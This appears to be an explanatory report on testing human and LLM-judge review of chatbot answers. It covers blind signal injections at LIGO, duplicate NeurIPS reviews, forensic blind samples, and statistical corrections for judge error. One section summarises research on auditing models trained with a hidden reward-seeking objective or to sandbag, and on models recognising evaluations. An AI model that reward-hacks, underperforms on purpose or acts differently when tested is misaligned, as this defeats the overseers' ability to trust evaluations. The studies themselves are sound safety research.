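The number of planted answers should vary at random, and some batches should contain none. If every batch had exactly one, reviewers would keep looking until they found something wrong and might relax once they had. They might also dismiss a real fault as the planted one. Batches with no planted answers show how often the procedure flags ordinary material.

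### LIGO's secret signal

Physicists used this design before anyone had directly detected gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space-time that collisions between very dense stars or black holes produce. LIGO, an American observatory with two detectors, worked with Virgo, a European detector. According to LIGO's account, the analysts agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add "zero, one, or maybe more" false signals during the 2009–2010 observations. The details went into an envelope that would stay closed until the search was complete. The colleagues moved the detectors' mirrors as a real wave would, so the test covered the instruments as well as the analysis.

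On 16 September 2010 the scientists on duty noticed a strong signal within about a minute. They alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at the part of the sky it seemed to come from. Several teams looked for an instrumental fault or environmental disturbance that could explain the signal.

They also had to estimate how often noise alone would produce such a signal. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how they did this. The analysts shifted one detector's data in time relative to the other's, so that most matches could only be coincidences. By repeating this with many different shifts, they obtained the equivalent of about 200,000 years of data. It contained five coincidences at least as strong as the signal, or one every 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of event, any of which could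 have produced a false alarm, they divided the 40,000 years by six and reported a rate of about one false alarm in 7,000 years.

The collaborations drafted a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that the paper was ready. They opened the envelope in March 2011 and learned that colleagues had made the signal. The procedure had passed the test, because its task was to recognise a signal of this kind, and the analysts could not have told from the data that it was false.

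The analysts had described two black holes in one part of the sky, while the envelope described a black hole and a neutron star in another. Within hours, they traced the mismatch to the secret team's software, which used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error for one detector. The office could have the same problem if the person planting a wrong income limit misreads the rules, which is another reason to have a second person confirm each planted fault.

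#### Two earlier tests and a forgotten one

Two blind signals in an earlier observing run had less satisfactory results. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that one arrived while distant earthquakes were shaking a detector, so a rule for excluding unreliable data removed that period from the main search. The analysts had planned to check the excluded data for strong signals, but the organisers revealed the blind signals first. When the analysts looked, they found the signal and judged that they would probably have pursued it, but this is weak evidence because they already knew it was there.

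The other signal was a short burst. The analysts found it, but *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) puts the chance of a similar event occurring by accident somewhere in their searches at about 10%. They neither confirmed it as a gravitational wave nor ruled it out. A review that allows "unsure" as a verdict needs a rule, written before the test, for whether "unsure" counts as a catch.

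Another signal went unnoticed for 18 years. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) reanalysed LIGO's old data with modern software and found what looked like a collision between two neutron stars in June 2007. It was not on any list of test signals. Only a non-public record of the forces applied to one of the mirrors showed that someone had injected it, and Fong and colleagues conclude that it was an undocumented blind test. The original search could not have found it, because only one detector was running and the software of the time needed at least two. If the office forgot to label a planted answer in its archive, a later auditor could count it as a real failure, or an engineer could use it to train the next chatbot.

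#### What the office could copy

LIGO's design could test whether, after an official rejects an answer, a supervisor takes the objection seriously, specialists investigate it, and the final report mentions it. It can also reveal faults in the rules for excluding cases, as the earthquake signal did.

But physicists can calculate quite precisely what a collision should look like in their data, and nobody can do that for a chatbot's natural mistakes. LIGO's analysts also spent six months on a single signal, while an official may spend two minutes on an answer. And one success is weak evidence about the catch rate, because a procedure that misses half of such signals has an even chance of passing a single test.

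### Two committees for the same papers

A blind test can also work without planted errors. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice sent about a tenth of its submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and reanalyse it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the larger 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

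In 2021 the committees did not know about the experiment. The organisers gave the copies the identification numbers of withdrawn submissions, to avoid revealing which papers had a duplicate. They also barred anyone invited to review one copy from seeing the other. Each copy went through the whole process, from the first reviews to the accept-or-reject recommendation.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
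| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The kappas, calculated here from the counts, are low. In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The small improvement in 2021 may not be real, because the 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers, slightly more than in 2014.

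Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. The 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if a weak acceptance paired with a rejection counts as agreement, as does a near-miss rejection paired with an ordinary acceptance. Other disagreements were more serious. In some, one committee noticed an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed.

The committees agreed even less about which papers needed an ethics review. One set flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three were on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not random. But whether a paper received an ethics review depended mostly on who read it. An office that relies on reviewers to refer unusual answers to a specialist could have the same problem without knowing it.

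Authors whose papers were duplicated knew about the experiment, since they had to reply to both sets of reviews. For 50 papers, they commented only on the copy with the higher scores. The committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated copies, compared with 25.8% of the other papers, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that the authors' behaviour may explain the difference. Blinding the reviewers is therefore not always enough if other people who know about the test can influence the verdict.

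The office could use this design to find out how much a verdict depends on which panel reviews the answer. It would send the same 100 of its 1,000 answers to two panels with different supervisors and compare the final decisions. Unlike a comparison of two officials, this test includes the effects of discussion and supervision.

Like other tests of agreement, the experiment can't show which committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence checked the review scores against later citations and found that scores did not predict how often other researchers cited the accepted papers. Scores did correlate with citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the process was better at identifying poor papers than good ones. However, citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder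 to see.

The comparison between reviewing research and reviewing chatbot answers also has limits, because research reviewers must judge novelty and importance, on which experts can reasonably disagree. Two panels checking whether a chatbot's answer includes the deadline should agree far more often. If they don't, the office has good reason to suspect its instructions or supervision.

### Blind samples in forensic laboratories

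Forensic laboratories use proficiency tests, in which an examiner analyses a sample whose correct result the tester already knows. The examiner usually knows that it is a test. In a blind proficiency test, the sample arrives as if it came from an ordinary police case.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised the US president, examined how reliable forensic comparisons are. It reviewed more than 2,000 papers on methods for comparing DNA, bitemarks, fingerprints, firearm marks, footwear and hair, according to a White House summary (2016). In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), PCAST argued that examiners' experience and confidence cannot replace measured error rates.

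For fingerprints, PCAST relied on two studies that gave examiners pairs of prints with known answers. When the prints came from different people and the examiner reached a conclusion, the examiner wrongly declared a match about once in 604 comparisons in one study and once in 24 in the other. Allowing for chance, PCAST estimated that the rates could be as high as one in 306 and one in 18. The second study's researchers thought most of its false matches might be clerical errors, but PCAST counted them anyway. Counting them makes sense in a test of a whole procedure, because a clerical error can send the wrong result to court just as a misread print can.

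The examiners knew they were taking part in a study, so their error rates in ordinary work may be different. PCAST wanted laboratories to adopt blind tests but did not think it realistic to require them yet. The Houston Forensic Science Center had already started using them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the center's quality division submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018. The laboratory had completed 901 by the end of that period, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

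Houston's test is the easiest of the four examples for the chatbot office to copy. Houston planted many routine cases with known answers over several years and tested every step from the arrival of a sample to the report. The office could do the same for income limits, forms and deadlines. Tone and helpfulness would be harder to test, because a tester can't prepare an answer with a known level of helpfulness the way a chemist can prepare a blood sample with a known level of alcohol.

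### Searching a model for a hidden objective

The tests described so far concern verdicts on individual cases, but some reviewers have to judge a whole model, including whether it has a tendency that its ordinary answers do not show. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of review with an auditing game. One team trained a language model to seek high scores from the automatic scoring system used in training, even where that system rewarded bad answers. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

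Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. This suggests that access matters, but because only one team had restricted access, differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

The game can test whether reviewers have the access and methods they need to investigate a model. It resembles ordinary review less than the other examples do, because the teams knew they were in an exercise and had a reason to keep searching. They all examined the same altered model, so the game could not show how often they would wrongly report a problem in a harmless one. The hidden objective was also planted deliberately, and one that develops by accident could be easier or harder to find.

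*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) addresses false accusations. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability, and another team had to identify those models. The second team could not reliably tell them from the harmless ones. A game in which every model had something to hide could not have shown this.

*AuditBench* (2026), a later test set, has 56 models that cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring a political position. Asking the models directly does not reveal the behaviour. Researchers can compare investigation methods more reliably with this many models than with a single game, but they should add unaltered models to measure false accusations.

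### Costs and limits

Blind tests usually produce few cases. As the calculations for planted errors showed, the office needs 59 catches out of 59 to claim a catch rate above 95%. At an average of two planted errors per weekly batch, that takes about 30 weeks. If the office changes its instructions or its LLM judge during that time, the result combines the catch rates of different procedures. An open test with 100 planted errors gives a more precise figure in a day, so it makes sense to measure the catch rate with open tests and use a smaller number of blind ones to check whether the procedure does noticeably worse in ordinary work.

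Duplicating reviews produces more cases but adds work. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment increased the committees' workload by about 10%. The organisers also needed a rule for disagreements. They accepted a paper if either committee recommended it and the other had found no fatal flaw, which added 92 papers to the conference. The chatbot office would probably prefer the opposite rule and hold back an answer that either panel rejected.

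Deception also strains the people being tested. Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, an insider's account of the 2010 signal, describes six months of exhausting work by people who kept wondering whether it was all a joke. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) reports that LIGO made no blind injections in the first run of its upgraded detectors and planned none for later runs, though it still injected signals openly to check its equipment and analysis. By then LIGO had detected real gravitational waves, which may have made blind injections less useful.

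The office can reduce this drawback by telling staff in advance that some answers may be tests, as LIGO did, without saying when or how many. It should also promise not to use the results to punish individuals. Officials who fear punishment have a strong reason to look for signs of a test, and the office would then learn less about their ordinary work.

Some reviewers will recognise a test anyway. After each batch, the secret-holder can ask the officials which answers they think were planted before revealing them. Suppose a batch of 1,000 answers has five planted ones, and an official names ten suspects. Ten random guesses would include an average of 0.05 planted answers, so even two correct suspicions would be strong evidence that the planted answers were distinguishable from the rest. The office should then report the catch rate separately for the planted answers that nobody suspected.

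An LLM judge that keeps no memory between requests can't learn from earlier ones that a test is under way, but it may recognise a test from the text. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The records showed AI systems at work, so the figure may not apply to a judge that reads short chatbot answers, and newer models may be better at it. The office can ask its own judge, in a separate session, to guess which answers are altered, as it could ask a person. If the judge does much better than chance, the secret-holder needs to write more natural faults.

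## Correcting a result for the reviewer's errors

A test with reference answers or planted errors lets the office measure its reviewers' catch rate, q0, and true-pass rate, q1. With these rates it can estimate how many outputs are sound, though not which ones. Most recent work on such corrections concerns LLM judges, but the arithmetic is the same for a panel of officials.

### From the reported share to the true share

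An LLM judge with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9 reviews 1,000 chatbot answers and passes 660 of them. If θ is the true share of sound answers, the share that the judge passes is, as before, the sum of its correct passes and its mistaken ones:

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = θ × (q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0)

This is a straight line. The judge would pass 30% of a batch that contained no sound answers at all, and each extra point of true quality raises the pass rate by only 0.6 points, which is the judge's J. To recover the true share, the office subtracts the 30% and divides by 0.6:

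θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1) = (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.60

Counting the answers confirms this. If 600 answers are sound, the judge passes 540 of them and 120 of the 400 faulty ones, for a total of 660.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening, to estimate how many people are ill from how many test positive. Statisticians call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

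This judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out when 75% of the answers are sound. The batch was below that point, so its raw score of 66% was too high. Above that point, the raw score would be too low. In general, the point is (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). With this judge, a chatbot that improved from 40% to 95% sound answers would appear to improve only from 54% to 87%.

The method also works for grades rather than pass or fail, but the office then needs to know how often the judge mistakes each grade for each of the others. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades on a six-step scale. It gave "weak accept" to about 312 of 1,000 items when 250 deserved it, and the correction reduced that to about 265. With six grades, 200 labelled items include only about ten for each of the rarest grades, so the office may have to merge some grades.

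### How uncertain the corrected share is

The office doesn't know q0 and q1 exactly, because it estimated them from a calibration set. If that set contains m0 faulty and m1 sound outputs, and the judge has reviewed n others, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The first term comes from chance variation in the batch, and the other two come from uncertainty about the judge's error rates. With 100 calibration items of each kind, the three terms are about 0.00022, 0.00034 and 0.00032. Their sum divided by 0.36 is 0.0025, and the square root of that is 0.05. The 95% interval is therefore 60% plus or minus about 10 points.

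An interval around the raw score that ignored the judge's errors would run from 63% to 69%, much narrower than the corrected one, but it would exclude the true value. Having the judge review more answers would not help much, because even an unlimited number would only narrow the corrected interval to plus or minus 8.4 points. Beyond 1,000 verdicts, the office gains more from extra human labels.

Small calibration sets need one more adjustment, because the formula treats a judge that makes no mistakes on ten items as perfect. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary wrong one to each half of the calibration set, and make a similar adjustment to the batch. This barely changes the interval in the worked example, which still runs from about 50% to 70%. They simulated the same judge 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true quality, and the adjusted interval contained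 the true value close to 95% of the time at every level. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except near a few levels of quality.

Another test of the correction used Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as the calibration set. The correction removed most of the error in the estimated win rates of six older models, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

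#### Which outputs to label

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels between faulty and sound outputs. Their approximate rule is

m0 / m1 = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

The rule needs rough values of q0 and q1, so they suggest starting with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind. In the worked example, the rule would split 200 labels between 94 faulty and 106 sound outputs, which is no better than an equal split. But if 90% of the answers were sound, the same judge would pass 84% of all answers, and the rule would assign 50 labels to faulty outputs and 150 to sound ones. That would narrow the interval from 9.7 points either way to 8.4.

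The earlier advice to collect more faulty answers had a different aim, which was to measure the catch rate. When the office wants to estimate the share of sound answers in a batch that is mostly sound, a small error in q1 distorts the estimate more than a small error in q0. The office can choose the split between sound and faulty answers only if it has answers whose quality it already knows, such as planted errors or an archive of checked answers.

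### Combining human labels with machine verdicts

Another approach doesn't use q0 and q1 at all. In prediction-powered inference, or PPI, people label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge reviews both the sample and the rest. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, describe an improved version, which for a pass rate becomes

estimate = share people passed in the sample + λ × (share the judge passed in the rest − share the judge passed in the sample)

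Suppose officials label 200 answers and pass 62% of them. The judge passes 69% of the same 200 answers but only 66% of the other 1,000. This suggests that the sample happened to be slightly better than the rest, so the office should lower its estimate. The weight λ determines by how much. At λ = 1, as in the original version of PPI, the estimate falls by the full three points to 59%. At λ = 0, the office ignores the judge and keeps its estimate at 62%.

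A judge that is too lenient is too lenient in both groups, and the subtraction removes the effect. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased judge. The choice of λ affects only the width of the interval. PPI++ sets it to

λ = Cov(human label, judge's verdict) / [(1 + r) × Var(judge's verdict)]

where r is the number of labelled outputs divided by the number of unlabelled ones. If the judge's verdicts have nothing to do with the human labels, the covariance is zero and the formula gives λ = 0. With enough labels, PPI++ therefore does at least as well as the human labels alone. For the judge in the worked example, the best λ is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 60.4%.

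The table compares the methods when officials label 200 random answers and the judge reviews another 1,000. The first case is the worked example. The second is the office's original review, with 90% sound answers and a catch rate of 0.6. The 95% intervals come from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | 60% sound, q0 = 0.7, q1 = 0.9 | 90% sound, q0 = 0.6, q1 = 0.9 |
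|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 66% ± 2.9 | 85% ± 2.2 |
| Human labels alone | 60% ± 6.8 | 90% ± 4.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 60% ± 9.9 | 90% ± 10.0 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 60% ± 6.5 | 90% ± 5.4 |
| PPI++ | 60% ± 5.6 | 90% ± 3.8 |

In both cases, the Rogan-Gladen interval is wider than the one from the 200 human labels alone. In the second case, it includes fault rates of both zero and one in five answers. PPI++ does best, but it makes the 200 labels only as informative as about 294 in the first case and about 235 in the second. That gain is too small for the judge to replace the office's officials.

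Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, if the calibration set is a random sample and both samples are large. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. In their simulations, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals when q0 and q1 were both 0.6.

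They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The calibration set had about 41 to 49 human votes. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. By a rough calculation, the same human votes alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so these judges seem to have added almost no precision.

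Other work supports that reading. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested PPI++ with 100 to 500 human labels, using judges whose preferences correlated only weakly with people's, and found a marginal improvement. *Regression for the Mean* (2024) found that PPI sometimes does worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels. The guarantee that PPI++ does no worse than human labels alone applies to large samples, where the office can estimate λ accurately.

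The sample must also be random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume that nobody chose items to label based on earlier results. If officials notice several bad answers about housing benefits and then label more answers on that topic, the standard interval no longer applies.

### When the calibration set differs from the batch

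Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen to PPI, despite its wider intervals, because it can still work when the share of sound outputs differs between the calibration set and the batch, whereas PPI can't. For example, in a planted-error test of 200 answers, half of them sound, a judge with q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9 passes 60%. PPI with λ = 1 then subtracts the extra ten points from this judge's pass rate on any batch. On a real batch in which 90% of the answers are sound, the judge passes 84%, and PPI gives 74%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 90%, because q0 and q1 are separate rates for faulty and sound answers and don't depend on the share of each.

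In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true share of correct answers in the batch at 50% and varied the share in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while PPI and two other estimators did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a competing method that uses a judge's graded scores and needs fewer labels, but describes this robustness as an advantage of Rogan-Gladen.

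The claim depends on the judge's error rates staying the same, but material can change in more ways than its mix of sound and faulty answers. If planted faults are easier to notice than natural ones, the test might show a catch rate of 70% when the judge catches only 50% of natural faults. In a batch with 10% faulty answers, the judge would pass 86% of all answers, and the correction would put the fault rate at 6.7%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or type of prompt may affect a judge differently in different datasets. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group and combining the results. Each group would need its own labels.

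*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers from the Nature journals, relies heavily on this assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether paired items from different reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, and it lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. Even with a judge this accurate (J = 0.84), the correction matters when the reported share is small. If GPT-5.4 called 5% of the pairs similar, the corrected share would be only about 2%, because GPT-5.4 wrongly calls about 3% of dissimilar pairs similar.

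### Reusing calibration for another model

If a judge's error rates were the same for every model, the office could measure them once and correct the scores of each new chatbot without paying for more labels. Fiedler examined what happens when this assumption fails. With shared error rates, the corrected difference between models A and B is

θB − θA = (pB − pA) / J

The correction divides the raw difference by J. If J is positive, the difference keeps its sign, so if the raw comparison ranks two models in the wrong order, the corrected one does too, by a larger margin.

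This happened in the MMLU-Pro biology comparison, where both judges' raw verdicts ranked Gemma 3 12B below Qwen 2.5 7B, although Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration. For the shared correction, he used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were already in use and Gemma were new. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

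| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | True difference | Raw | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
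| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and the 95% intervals did not reveal the error. They ran from −49 to −19 for Mistral Large and from −34 to −12 for Gemma 4. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting intervals were roughly 100 points wide or more, too wide to be of use in choosing a model.

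PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead by nine or ten points. Its interval excluded the true value with Mistral Large as the judge and only just included it with Gemma 4. Doubling the number of labels hardly changed the estimates but narrowed the intervals, and both then excluded the true value. These errors may be weaker evidence against the method than they seem, because one unlucky sample could explain them all. With such weak judges, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, and all the biology estimates used the same random third of the questions.

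In biology, most of the gap in J between Gemma and Qwen comes from the true-pass rate, although Fiedler draws attention to the judges' low catch rate for Gemma. Both judges passed about 75% of Gemma's correct answers and 98% or 99% of Qwen's. The difference in catch rates was small enough to be due to chance. The judges saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and had to decide whether it led to the right answer. Some of Gemma's correct answers may have come with incomplete reasoning, in which case a few rejections were arguably fair.

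Fiedler's simulation shows that this was not specific to the biology questions. Model B was always five points more accurate than model A. In one series, the judge's J was 0.05 higher for B, and Fiedler varied the judge's overall quality. Even with a moderately good judge, the shared correction's 95% interval contained the true difference too rarely. In the other series, J was 0.3 for model A, and the gap in J between the models rose from 0 to 0.3. At the largest gap, the shared correction was worse than no correction, with more bias and less reliable intervals. The intervals from PPI++ with separate labels contained the true difference close to 95% of the time throughout, in conditions that Fiedler describes as favourable to it.

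PPI does not avoid the drawback of using separate labels. Fiedler shows that when PPI++ has to use labels from another model, it is unbiased only if λ = 1/J, which makes its formula identical to Rogan-Gladen.

#### Checking whether reuse is safe

Fiedler recommends comparing J between the models, with an interval for the difference, before sharing a calibration set. He describes this comparison as a warning signal rather than proof of safety, and the mathematics results support him. The intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges, but the shared correction showed a clear lead for Qwen even though the two models were nearly equal.

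J is also the wrong quantity to compare on its own. Fiedler derives the error that results from using model B's rates to correct model A's score:

error = [θA × (q1,A − q1,B) − (1 − θA) × (q0,A − q0,B)] / J for model B

If a judge is more lenient towards model A than model B, its true-pass rate (q1) is higher for A and its catch rate (q0) is lower. These changes cancel out in J, but both add to the error in the corrected comparison. Suppose 60% of each model's answers are sound, and the judge has q0 = 0.7 and q1 = 0.9 for B but q0 = 0.65 and q1 = 0.95 for A. J is 0.6 for both, yet the shared correction would put A 8.3 points ahead.

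In Fiedler's engineering results, Mistral Large had a catch rate of 0.64 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen, a difference too large to attribute to chance, but its true-pass rate was slightly higher for Gemma. The interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead when the true lead was 1.2 points. An office that wants to reuse a calibration set should therefore compare q0 and q1 separately.

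How often judges treat models differently is less clear. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this for AI agents in a preregistered study. In 10 of 90 comparisons between two agents, the judge's errors differed enough between the agents to distort the result significantly. The average error in a comparison was 4.3 points and the largest was 13.1. On tasks that both agents had failed, the judge accepted one agent's failures significantly more often than the other's in about 27% of the comparisons. Most comparisons showed no clear problem, though some tests may have been too small to detect one. Applying one agent's error rates to another failed, which the study attributes to real differences in the rates as well as added noise.

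For the office, a new version of the chatbot is a new model in this sense. The office should label at least some of the new version's answers before applying the old error rates, although this offsets some of the work saved by reusing those rates.

### What to report with a judge-based score

Fiedler ends with a checklist for reports. Together with the problems above, it suggests that anyone who publishes a score from an LLM judge should state:

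1. whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method;
2. how many outputs the judge reviewed and how many it passed;
3. the counts behind q0 and q1, with intervals, and the judge model and prompt they apply to;
4. how large the calibration set was, which model wrote its outputs and whether it was a random sample of the batch;
5. a confidence interval, and whether it allows for chance in the batch, in the calibration set and between repeated runs of the judge;
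6. for a comparison of models, q0 and q1 for each model, with intervals for the differences.

If two models answered the same questions, the interval should also use the difference between their scores on each question, because both models tend to do badly on the hard ones.

The office could cover most of this list in a few sentences. Its judge passed 660 of 1,000 answers. Officials had labelled a separate set of 200 answers from the same chatbot, and the judge rejected 70 of the 100 faulty answers and passed 90 of the 100 sound ones. The corrected share of sound answers is 60%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 70%. Readers can check the correction by redoing it from these counts.

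### When J is too low for correction to help

Because the correction divides by J, it also magnifies chance errors. The next table gives the 95% intervals for a batch with 60% sound answers, 1,000 verdicts and 200 human labels. They are calculated for a judge that recognises sound and faulty answers equally well. Rogan-Gladen uses labels for 100 sound and 100 faulty answers, while PPI++ uses a random sample of 200. The human labels from that random sample would alone give an interval of plus or minus 6.8 points.

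| J | q0 and q1 | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | ± 6.5 | ± 4.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | ± 10.7 | ± 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | ± 17.9 | ± 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | ± 37.9 | ± 6.7 |

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels from the batch. Even with unlimited machine verdicts, a judge with equal error rates needs a J of at least 0.71, and that is enough only if half the outputs are sound. If 90% are sound, it needs a J of about 0.86, which means judging 93% of sound outputs and 93% of unsound ones correctly. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this requirement, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini already met it.

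A corrected score can be less accurate than the raw one. In the office's original review, the raw score was wrong by five points. With 200 labels from a random sample, the corrected score has a standard error of about five points, so on average it is no more accurate. The correction is still useful because the interval around the corrected score usually contains the true value.

With PPI++, a judge with a low J does little harm but adds almost no precision. If J is 0.2, paying for 1,000 machine verdicts would narrow the office's interval by about a tenth of a point.

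No formula can correct the result if the judge rejects nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, the judge reported no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When the judge rejects nothing, p is 1 and the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes q0 / (q0 + q1 − 1), which is never below 100%, so the corrected number of defects is zero or less.

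Rogan-Gladen remains useful when an office cannot get fresh labels for every batch. The office could measure q0 and q1 once with 200 labels, then use them to correct a year of monthly scores for the same chatbot. But any error in the two rates would affect all twelve months in the same way, so averaging the months would not remove it. If J is below about 0.7 and officials can label a random sample of each batch, those labels are a better basis for the estimate, and PPI++ can optionally refine it.

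## Whether several reviewers are independent

An office whose reviewer misses too many faults can add reviewers, but this helps only to the extent that they miss different faults. Suppose three officials each miss 30% of the faulty chatbot answers, and the office holds back any answer that at least one of them rejects. If their misses are independent, meaning that one official missing a faulty answer doesn't change the chance that the others miss it, only 2.7% of the faulty answers get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

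Now suppose that no official can see a fifth of all faults, perhaps because their instructions leave out deadlines. Each official could still miss 30% of all faults, made up of the 20% that none of them can see and an eighth of the other 80%. All three would then miss 20.2% of the faults (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³), and a hundred officials with the same instructions would still miss 20%. Each official catches 70% of faults in both cases, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

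| Rule for rejecting an answer | Faults missed if officials are independent | Faults missed if a fifth are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 30% | 30% |
| Any one of three rejects it | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| At least two of three reject it | 21.6% | 23.4% |

A majority vote catches few extra faults even when the officials are independent, because two of them have to notice the same fault. Its advantage is that it rejects fewer sound answers. If each of the three officials wrongly rejects 10% of sound answers, again independently, the office would hold back 27% of sound answers when one rejection is enough, but only 3% under a majority vote.

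### The effective number of reviewers

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much a group of similar respondents is worth, and it applies to reviewers too. If n reviewers make errors with an average correlation of r between any two of them, then

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation r between reviewers' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when reviewers always err together. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, but correlated errors only partly cancel, so the average has (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of the variance of a single score. This makes n reviewers equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For example, five reviewers with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent reviewers.

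| Correlation of errors | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

However many reviewers the office hires, the effective number can't exceed 1/r. In the example with the invisible faults, r is 0.58 and the three officials are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. The same limit applies to a safety assessment whose pieces of evidence share an assumption. But the formula describes the precision of an average, not the share of faults that every reviewer misses, so the office has to count those faults to find that share.

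### Errors that language models share

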